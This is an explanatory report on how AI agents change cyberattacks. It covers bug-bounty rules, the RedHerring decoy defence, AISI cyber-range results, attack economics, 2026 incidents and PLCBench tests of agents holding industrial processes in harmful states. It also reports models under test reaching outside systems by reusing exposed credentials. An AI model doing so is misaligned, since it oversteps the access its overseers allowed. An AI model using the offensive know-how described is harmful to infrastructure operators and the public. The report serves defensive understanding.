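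Precision also doesn't measure how much each finding matters. The severe flaw that curl confirmed in September came from OSS-Scanner as well, and finding it was probably worth a great many reports of trivial bugs.

Curl has tried several ways to keep up with vulnerability reports. It accepted none in July, and *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) says the pause went well. Since October 26, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help check them. Attackers can read them too, but Stenberg considers the risk acceptable for minor flaws. The project also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because reporters can appeal to the CVE Program, and another organisation would then issue the record.

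### Making reporters prove their findings

A maintainer who receives a report without a working proof has to build one, both to confirm the flaw and to test the fix. Requiring a proof moves that work to the reporter. Language models have made the work much easier, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says a good proof now takes only "a prompt or two". The requirement should therefore deter fewer honest researchers than it once did, but also fewer people who submit reports in bulk. A working proof also does not settle whether the behaviour it shows is a vulnerability.

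Some flaws are also impossible to prove safely. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) describe such a case in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. The company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and the reviewers wanted proof that someone could exploit them. Providing it would have meant carrying out an attack, so GitGuardian did not, and the reviewers closed the reports without paying.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for valid reports, and the platforms that host them have introduced several other rules:

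| Programme or platform | Rule |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Each report needs a working demonstration |
| Immunefi | New researchers may submit one report a day until one earns a payment |
| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit, which they lose if the report is spam |
| Code4rena | Researchers with a poor record may submit fewer reports |
| Sherlock | Researchers receive payment only above a minimum number and share of valid reports |
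| Bugcrowd | Mass submission of poor reports leads to a permanent ban |
| Node.js | Researchers without a track record on HackerOne cannot submit |

These rules can backfire because they burden researchers but not attackers, who never submit reports. Oyama and colleagues use a game-theoretic model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Researchers take part only if they expect to earn enough to make up for their expenses and effort, including the effort of complying with the rules. If a rule drives some researchers away, attackers find more of the flaws first, but the software maker has fewer reports to review.

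In the main example, a stricter rule reduces the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The change in the software maker's total cost is

1.18 − 5.58*β*,

where *β* is the cost of reviewing the reports that one unit of search effort produces. The 1.18 is the extra damage from attacks minus the savings on bounties, and 5.58*β* is the saving on triage. The rule loses money if *β* is below about 0.21 and saves money above that. The turning point is higher for companies that would suffer more from a breach, so they are the most likely to lose from strict rules. The researchers who remain each win more often, by about a third in this example, so a platform that looks only at its active researchers might think the rule is working.

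The units are arbitrary, and a company can't easily measure its own *β*. The model also leaves out worthless reports, which are the main reason for having such rules, and assumes that every report takes the same effort to check. It therefore shows that strict rules have a hidden drawback, but not that the rules in the table do more harm than good. A company that is free to change its bounty can also reduce the number of reports by paying less, and in the main example it then never gains from the stricter rule.

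Oyama and colleagues offer a test that uses a company's own records. A rule has certainly helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a rule saves $200,000 and the company receives four fewer such reports, the rule has helped as long as a breach costs less than $50,000. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might not have found the four unreported flaws.

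### Attackers have to check too

Attackers also have to find out which candidate flaws are real, though they can stop at the first one that works and don't need to write a report or agree with anyone about severity. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how long this checking took in 300 searches of open-source projects by an agent running on the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Checking a candidate took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and checking took up 73.8% of the total time. In an average search, the agent formed 32 candidates, began checking 24 of them and abandoned 63% of those checks.

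The researchers built a defence called RedHerring, which adds harmless code that looks vulnerable so that an agent wastes effort checking it. The defender does not need to know where the real flaws are. Each decoy imitates the path from outside input to a dangerous operation in a real CVE, but blocks that path with a condition that no input can meet.

The condition has to be hard for an attacker to rule out. One version uses the remainders of square numbers. A square divided by 7 always leaves 0, 1, 2 or 4. Any number that leaves 6 when divided by 77, which is 7 × 11, also leaves 6 when divided by 7, so it can't be a square. A decoy that runs its dangerous operation only for a number whose square leaves 6 when divided by 77 will therefore never run it. This is easy to check with 77, so RedHerring uses the product of two very large primes and keeps the primes secret. The defender, who knows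 the primes, can quickly check that the condition is impossible, but an attacker who sees only the product has no known practical way to do so.

The remainder must also be impossible for both primes, as 6 is for 7 and 11. If it were impossible for only one, anyone could expose the decoy with a standard calculation, without knowing the primes.

Zhang and colleagues added five decoys to each of 70 test cases from 33 projects. Five models searched both the original and altered code, with each run limited to three hours and 300 rounds. With decoys present, the models found between 38.7% (GLM-5.3) and 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash) fewer real vulnerabilities. They spent 31–51% of their output on the decoys, and those that spent more had a larger drop in real vulnerabilities found. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring but kept returning to the decoy and submitted five failed proofs.

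Further tests on Qwen3.8-Flash suggest that, to work, a decoy must both look dangerous and be hard to rule out. Harmless code behind a simple condition that could never be met attracted more of the agent's output than either kind of incomplete decoy, but it reduced discoveries the least. The agent read the code and moved on because there was nothing to check.

Telling the agent about the decoys is the most direct test of whether attackers could adapt. With this warning, Qwen3.8-Flash spent less effort on the decoys but still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities in the code containing them than in the original code, where it received the same warning. The warning also reduced its discoveries in the original code, apparently because it made the agent less likely to accept real candidates.

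A determined attacker could go further, most simply with a larger budget. Each case had only five decoys, so they should take up a smaller share of a search that lasts days instead of three hours. An attacker could also limit the time spent on each candidate, but would then miss real flaws that are slow to prove. For established open-source projects, old releases without decoys are already public, and many of the flaws that AI systems find are years old. In RedHerring's tests, the agent had only the altered version. The tests also counted only flaws that crash the program, and did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The defence would probably slow many attackers down, but the measured reductions may not hold against one who prepares for it.

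Decoys demand little computing from the defender. Adding five prepared decoys took about 69 minutes per case and slowed the programs by less than 1%. But the source code grew by 13.8%, and people have to maintain and review the extra code. Decoys would also mislead well-meaning outside researchers, some of whom would report them as real flaws. A company could give its own security team a list of the decoys, but an open-source project like curl, which receives hundreds of reports from strangers, could not share a list with them without also giving it to attackers.

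## From single flaws to whole networks and neglected targets

Even if an attacker could use Quillview's missing length check to take control of the hospital's document server, the patient records might be in a database on another machine, and the server might have permission to open only scanned letters. To reach the records, or to lock every computer in the building and demand a ransom, the attacker would have to get past several more barriers, most of them unrelated to Quillview.

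### The stages of an intrusion

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a US government contractor, divides an intrusion into seven stages. At the hospital, they might go like this:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns which of the hospital's machines face the internet and what they run.
2. Initial access: a malicious document gives the attacker control of the document server. At another hospital, a deceived employee might hand over a password instead.
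3. Foothold: the attacker makes sure that restarting the server will not end the intrusion.
4. Credential access: an old backup script turns out to contain an administrator's password.
5. Privilege escalation: the password gives the attacker more rights than the document server had.
6. Lateral movement: the attacker uses those rights to enter other machines, often repeating the previous two stages on each.
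7. Objective: the attacker takes over the system that manages staff accounts, and with it almost everything else.

In this example, the attacker needed a software flaw only for initial access. After that, the attacker relied on a password left in the wrong place and an account with more rights than its work required. Weak passwords, excess permissions and misconfigurations (settings that leave something open by mistake) can let someone do things the owner did not permit. They usually get no CVE record, because the catalogue covers products and these weaknesses belong to one organisation's installation. An insecure factory setting can get a record because every customer receives it, but a setting that the hospital's own technician changed will not. The 2026 surge in CVE records therefore excludes most of these weaknesses, and software updates rarely remove them.

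AI agents can search for misconfigurations too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a separate copy of AISI's research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not be able to read. Network configuration usually lacks a clear test of whether a finding is real, but here an agent that retrieved the data had clearly found a real flaw. One model found a chain of five steps that let any user reach other users' work and data, without those users doing anything. The tokens cost under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

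AISI also had a model review the platform's source code without testing anything. This method produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented. It was the easiest method to start but needed the most staff time, because the most experienced engineers had to spend so long sorting the reports.

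An attacker would rarely have a copy of the network to practise on, and a failed attempt on a live one can set off an alarm. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some unexpected traffic and the agents' repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

### The Last Ones

To measure whether AI agents can carry out a whole intrusion, researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32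 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps each.

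Long attacks are sensitive to small differences in reliability. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. With 32 steps, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes 3% of the time. At 96% it finishes 27% of the time, and at 98% about half the time. Real attacks are more forgiving, because an agent can retry a step or look for another route, and the steps are not equally hard. But the formula helps explain how a fairly small improvement in a model could greatly increase the number of complete attacks. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

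Open-weight models were some way behind. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A run using the full 100-million-token budget cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. AISI built vulnerabilities into it, and the agent starts each run with access to the network. Nobody monitors the network, it has no defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not tell from this result whether it could attack well-defended ones.

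### A network built to resist attack

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the corporate, management and research parts each had a separate system of accounts. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and software on the machines looked for malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The models started with a connection but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research computers.

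In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Both successful models designed experiments to test their ideas about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

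AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help from them. Zero Energy also lacked some defences that a careful company would have. No person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines had no updates from September 2026 or later. The lack of any response to alarms is probably the most important gap, since the median run took 15 hours, which would give a night shift time to notice something.

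A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the outer machines first, which AISI had meant to be necessary. This made the test easier, but it is also an example of how hard misconfigurations are to avoid, since specialists had spent months securing a small network and still left one in it. An ordinary company has more machines, real users and old systems nobody has removed, so it may well have more of these mistakes. On the other hand, most companies now depend on cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include. All the runs were on one network, so they show how reliably the models could get through it, not what share of companies they could break into.

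Attackers do not always need the best model. In August 2026, Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap software wrapped around the models then closed the gap. Ranking models without such software could therefore make defenders too confident that only a few closely guarded models are dangerous.

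### When a target is worth attacking

An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when

*pV* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the payoff from a success and *C* is the cost of attacking one target. Suppose that an attack on a small dental practice has a 30% chance of earning $5,000, so its expected payoff is $1,500. The table compares an attack that takes $3,000 of an expert's time with one that takes $400 of computing.

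| | Expert | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $3,000 | $400 |
| Expected profit | −$1,500 | $1,100 |
| Smallest payoff worth pursuing at a 30% chance | $10,000 | about $1,330 |
| Smallest chance worth taking for $5,000 | 60% | 8% |

The dental practice was safe from the expert because it was not worth the trouble. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that much of security has depended on small targets not being worth an expert's effort. Attackers either concentrated on a few valuable organisations or used generic automated tools against thousands, because tailoring an attack to each small victim cost too much. An AI agent can adapt to each target, and the attacker can still profit if most attempts fail.

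Rare software has had similar protection. Developing an exploit has a fixed cost, *F*, however many organisations use the software. An attack on *n* of them pays only if

*n*(*pV* − *C*) > *F*.

The AI agent's expected profit is $1,100 per target, so an exploit that costs $100,000 to develop pays for itself only if at least 91 organisations use the software. If AI reduces the development cost to $5,000, five are enough. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to take more interest in embedded devices and niche web services that hardly anyone maintains, both as targets in themselves and as a way into better-protected systems connected to them.

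The number of attackers could also grow. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, even with eight hours and an AI chatbot from August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required almost no security knowledge. In one case, a model built on progress another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion could therefore make the next one cheaper.

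### The costs that remain

Computing is only part of what an attack costs. A criminal still has to turn access into money, which can mean negotiating a ransom or selling data, and then hiding where the money came from. There is also the risk of arrest. If *m* is the cost of collecting the money after a success and *r* is the expected legal cost of an attempt, the expected profit becomes

*p*(*V* − *m*) − *C* − *r*.

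Suppose that collecting $5,000 from the dental practice costs $2,000, and that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an arrest that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. The expected profit is then 0.3 × $3,000 − $400 − $500, which is zero. If better monitoring also halves the chance of success, the attacker loses an average of $450 per attempt. These figures are invented, and real ones would vary widely, but they show that cheap computing does not automatically make every small organisation a worthwhile target. The remaining costs matter most when the payoff is small, as it tends to be for neglected targets.

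AI may also reduce some of these costs. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read a victim's documents to find what is most valuable, which would raise *V*. Avoiding detection may also get easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Russia-linked malware, aimed at Ukrainian organisations, that an AI model had apparently padded with harmless code as camouflage. One program checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Such padding might fool a simple scanner, but it also gave Google's analysts something distinctive to recognise.

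Attackers can pay less than the list price for computing. Google found that some get access to leading models by automatically creating accounts and abusing free trials.

Legal risk is harder to reduce through automation. Attacking ten thousand small organisations instead of ten large ones gives the police many more victims and more evidence, although this may not deter a criminal whose own government shows no interest. Failed attempts can also alert a victim and reveal the technique, which the software's maker can then block for everyone. Zhuo and colleagues' argument that failures hardly matter is therefore most convincing for attacks that use widely known weaknesses, because the attacker has no secret to lose.

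A government spy agency does not have to collect a ransom and has little fear of arrest, so cheaper attacks might lead it to watch a supplier or a local charity that would never have justified an expert's time.

### What attackers have done so far

AI companies can see what people ask their models, so they have some of the firmest evidence that attackers use AI. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. In May 2026, Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google also reported that another state-linked group had asked its Gemini model to play a security expert and help find flaws in routers' built-in software. These prompts show what the groups were trying to do, but not whether they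 led to a successful attack.

Google also found a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents could choose their next tool based on what they had learned and check suspected vulnerabilities with little supervision. Google does not report the outcome for either target. Booz Allen gives a second-hand account of a later case, from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous systems against several government organisations in one Asian country.

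The flaw and the exploit in the criminals' zero-day that Google reported in May were real, but AI's role is an inference, which Google makes with "high confidence". Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many organisations at once, but it is unclear whether they did. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented them, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the attackers' implementation probably hindered them.

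The flaw was a logic error in a web-based tool for managing computers. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof of identity at login. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed stolen credentials for every target.

By autumn, the evidence of ordinary attacks was stronger. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had told the NCSC about attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These are software packages, originally written for authorised security testing, that let an AI model run an attack. Criminals combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One package, Artex, was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI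 has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited known types of weakness and their agents used existing tools, but the agents worked faster than people, tried everything and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Models under test have got into real companies in much the same way. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes incidents over the summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

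This fits the economic argument better than it fits the idea that attackers mainly need new zero-days. It also means familiar precautions still work, and the NCSC believes they could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, though a dental practice with no IT staff will find them harder to apply than a bank will. The agents' attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone writes a stealthier framework.

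It is less clear how much the total number of attacks has grown. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), officials in early November had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Both can be true if the increase began from a low level, or if criminals were using agents for attacks they would have made anyway. The figures may also miss more careful attackers, because noisy agents are the easiest to notice and a quiet intrusion may leave no sign of AI use.

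## From access to a controller to a physical effect

An attacker who gets through a waterworks' office network to a pump's controller still has to make the pump run wrongly for long enough to do harm. In ordinary software, an exploit usually takes effect as soon as it runs. A plant responds more slowly, and its control program keeps correcting any deviations it measures.

### What happens to a command

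A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs in a continuous loop, reading the sensors and operators' settings, working out what each pump and valve should do, and sending the commands. The water level then changes, and the next cycle starts from the new level.

Suppose a PLC completes ten cycles a second and controls a pump that fills a tank at 50 cubic metres an hour. The tank is at its limit, so the pump is off. An attacker changes the pump's command to "on", and the PLC accepts the change. On the next cycle, the program detects that the tank is full and switches the pump off again. Even if the pump had started instantly, it would have added only about 1.4 litres.

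A command can also change a value in a PLC without having the effect the attacker wants. A PLC may hold thousands of values, many identified only by a number, and its program might never use the one the attacker picked. Even if the attacker changes a value that matters, such as the tank's water-level limit, another rule in the program might open a drain when the water starts to rise.

Getting a controller to accept a command is therefore only an early step. To do lasting harm, the attacker has to find the right values, change them in a way the program will not undo, and keep the process in a bad state. The makers of Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, managed this after extensive preparation for one plant.

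### What stands behind the controller

Plants where a failure could be dangerous often have a separate safety system with its own sensors and controller. It intervenes only when a pressure, temperature or level passes a set limit, and then shuts the process down. An attacker who takes over the ordinary PLC does not automatically control the safety system, but the separation may be incomplete, for example if engineers program both from the same computer. Attackers have also targeted safety systems directly, most famously with the Triton malware in 2017.

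Other protections have no software. An overflow pipe carries away excess water, a spring-loaded valve opens under too much pressure, and a thermal cut-out disconnects a motor that overheats. Nobody can change these over a network, but each protects against only one kind of harm, so an overflow pipe will not stop a plant from adding too much chlorine.

Running the equipment by hand is another fallback, but it works only if someone is on site, knows how to do it and realises something is wrong. If the attacker has also falsified the readings in the control room, the operator may not find out until customers complain.

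### 240 attempts on real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents could turn access to a PLC into a lasting physical effect. The study used commercial controllers from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to a simulated process. A computer calculated the temperatures and water levels, sent them to the PLC as sensor readings, and applied the PLC's commands to the simulation. This kept the behaviour of a real controller without risking damage to real equipment.

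The four processes were a single tank, a heated process, a vessel in which the controller managed both level and temperature, and a set of four connected tanks. The agent had to hold each process in a specified harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. The four-tank task was the most awkward, because one tank had to be too full while another stayed within a middle range.

Five models each attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. An agent had up to an hour and 100 actions per run. Conventional software scored each run from records of the network traffic and the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success. The agents sustained the physical objective in 75 runs (31.3%).

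| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 240 | – |
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 | 4 |
| Held an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

In almost all the failed runs, the agent either never obtained a valid reading (98 runs) or changed a relevant value but could not sustain the effect (62 runs). Very few runs failed between these two stages, partly because the researchers had set up the controllers to accept changes.

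Whether agents got a reading depended heavily on the controller. They succeeded in 118 of 120 runs on the Siemens and Schneider devices, but in only 24 of 120 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi ones. GPT-5.5 produced 16 of those 24 successes and Gemini 3.5 Flash the other 8. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 never got a reading from either device. Each manufacturer's protocol was tested on only one controller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the protocol from that of the device or the available software.

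Zhou and colleagues describe this obstacle as friction and warn operators not to rely on it. In a further test that supports their warning, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs on a software imitation of a PLC that used one common protocol. They then sustained the objective in 30 of those runs (50%), close to the 55% for runs on the physical controllers that had also changed a relevant value. The easier interface removed the early failures but did not make the process easier to control.

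Success after that point depended on the process:

| Process | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that sustained the effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Heated process | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| Combined level and temperature | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 | 33% |

With the four tanks, most of the unsuccessful agents never produced a lasting disturbance. With the heated process and the combined one, 65 of 70 produced a disturbance, but 26 of them did not sustain it long enough to meet the full objective for 30 seconds.

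The successful runs exploited gaps in the control programs. In the single tank, automatic recovery began somewhat above the level the agent had to hold. In the combined process, the program responded to a high level by adjusting the inlet and drain but not the heater. An engineer thinking about accidents might accept such gaps because a faulty tank would probably keep filling until recovery started, but an attacker can deliberately hold the level just below that point. Zhou and colleagues do not present these gaps as flaws in the manufacturers' products.

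Success rates differed widely between models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs (79%), while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 (19%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, succeeded in 5 of 48. GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, though it succeeded in all three runs for only 9 of them. An attacker would presumably choose the best model available, so 79% is probably more relevant than the average. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 have appeared since.

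### What better feedback changed

Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 of the runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, where getting a reading was easy, and left out the single tank. This time the agents could also see intermediate physical values, the state of the control loops and short summaries of recent changes, but they still did not know what the controller's stored values meant.

| | Original feedback | Richer feedback |
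|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 |
| Changed a relevant value | 86 | 89 |
| Held an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 69 | 78 |
| Held the full objective for 30 seconds | 38 | 57 |
| Success after changing a relevant value | 44.2% | 64.0% |

The extra information barely affected whether agents could find and change relevant values, but it made a large difference to what they achieved afterwards. This makes sense, because an agent that can see how the process responds can correct its next change.

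Detailed monitoring data is therefore useful to an attacker who can also send commands. Operators need the data too, so Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping access to it separate from permission to change anything. They also suggest checking each change against the current state of the process and guarding against dangerous combinations of values as well as extreme individual values. They did not test any of these defences.

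### What the agents did not have to do

PLCBench skipped the hardest part of many intrusions by giving the agents a network connection to the PLC and its address. The agents also had a description of the process, a physical objective, live readings and public software for communicating with industrial devices. The researchers instructed them to change one value or a small group at a time and check the response. Before the runs, the researchers had confirmed that each objective was achievable.

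The agents had to work out which protocol the controller used, what its stored values meant and how to reach the objective. They did not receive the control program or an attack procedure. But no operator was watching, and no independent safety system could intervene. The simulation also left out damage to equipment and effects on the rest of a plant.

Some rules made the task harder than a real attack. The researchers limited how quickly agents could send requests and barred them from using the controller's management functions or running a continuous loop of commands.

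The 31.3% is therefore a success rate for one late part of an attack. If an attacker had a 30% chance of reaching a plant's PLC and then succeeded as often as the average agent, the overall chance would be about 9%. If operators or safety systems stopped 50% of those attempts, it would fall to less than 5%. The 30% and 50% figures are invented, and the real ones would vary widely between plants.

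Even so, the results challenge a prediction in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that using machine learning to model an industrial process would make good attackers better but would not help less sophisticated ones. In PLCBench, agents recovered much of the specialised knowledge by experimenting. A less skilled attacker might now be able to do the same, but would still need access, a harmful objective and a way to see how the process responded.

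### From the office network to the plant

Cooling Tower, another of AISI's cyber ranges, includes some of the earlier stages that PLCBench leaves out. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, although it had completed The Last Ones. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT sections. Neither model reached the control system, so their failures are not evidence that they could not attack industrial equipment.

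A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. AISI does not say where the other seven attempts stopped. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The cyber range was small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

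The IT stages have probably become less of an obstacle since then, because newer models can get through Zero Energy's better protected network. An attacker often has to cross a network like that before reaching OT, although the Zero Energy range did not test OT itself.

In an isolated laboratory, Booz Allen tested whether AI models could get from a plant's outer network to its machinery. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They reached an industrial control network just over 16 minutes after compromising its perimeter. The score on PLCBench was only 31.3%, but the two tests had different objectives, and moving a piece of equipment may be much easier than holding a process in a harmful state. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has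 an interest in people taking the threat seriously.

Frenos, another security company, tested only whether models could plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to specific objectives. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to produce a complete plan.

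| Models in the Frenos study | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models did not carry out these plans, so a 90% success rate does not mean 90% of attacks would work. In PLCBench, agents that had already changed a relevant value still failed to sustain the effect 45% of the time. Frenos did not name the models, which makes its results hard for others to check. However, its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said the software guiding the models was fairly simple and a better version could have improved their scores.

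### Attacks on real controllers in 2026

Attackers have been reaching industrial controllers without any new vulnerability. US agencies have tracked a group they believe is affiliated with Iran, which has targeted PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the group used a manufacturer's legitimate configuration software to connect to controllers exposed to the internet. It then took project files from the devices and manipulated the data on operators' displays.

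Project files can describe how a controller's program works, information that PLCBench's agents did not have. In July, the FBI, CISA and other agencies added guidance to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) on detecting malicious changes to the programs inside one manufacturer's PLCs. They also warned that the attackers had targeted devices from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

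Also in July, attackers targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems, all with equipment exposed to the internet, according to a later count by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that many of the PLCs were connected directly to cellular modems. State officials cited by McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, said more than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota.

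Some of the attacks disrupted operations. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that attackers changed passwords and network addresses, leading to boil-water notices and manual operation. Utilities also issue boil-water notices as a precaution, so a notice does not mean that the water was contaminated. The number of attacks may have been much higher than CISA's July count. *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (McLaughlin, December 2026) cites experts who said that the summer's hackers had compromised hundreds of American water facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

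Suspicion fell on groups linked to Iran, but federal agencies had not attributed the July attacks by late August (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*).

These attacks required much less skill than the PLCBench tasks. Someone who changes a controller's password can lock out its operators without knowing anything about water treatment. The staff may then have to run the plant by hand, which is expensive and tiring even if the water stays safe. The difficulty of controlling a physical process therefore protects well against carefully engineered damage, but not against simple disruption.

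The clearest official evidence of AI in this kind of activity is an August advisory about Siemens controllers, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and other agencies, 2026). It says that attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses, and disguising the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They looked for poorly protected controllers on the internet, including some with default login settings, and their targets included safety models. The most affected sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

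The agencies thought the attackers were probably testing and refining their tools against particular controllers, and reading data from the devices to prepare for later disruption. The advisory lists damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences but does not report that either had happened. It also does not link the AI-written scripts to the July attacks on water systems, so those attacks are weak evidence of what AI adds.

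The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools for industrial systems, but they give no measurements. Their mostly familiar advice is to inventory controllers, disconnect them from the internet, install security updates, restrict access and watch for unusual activity. One warning sign is a pattern of connections that looks automated.

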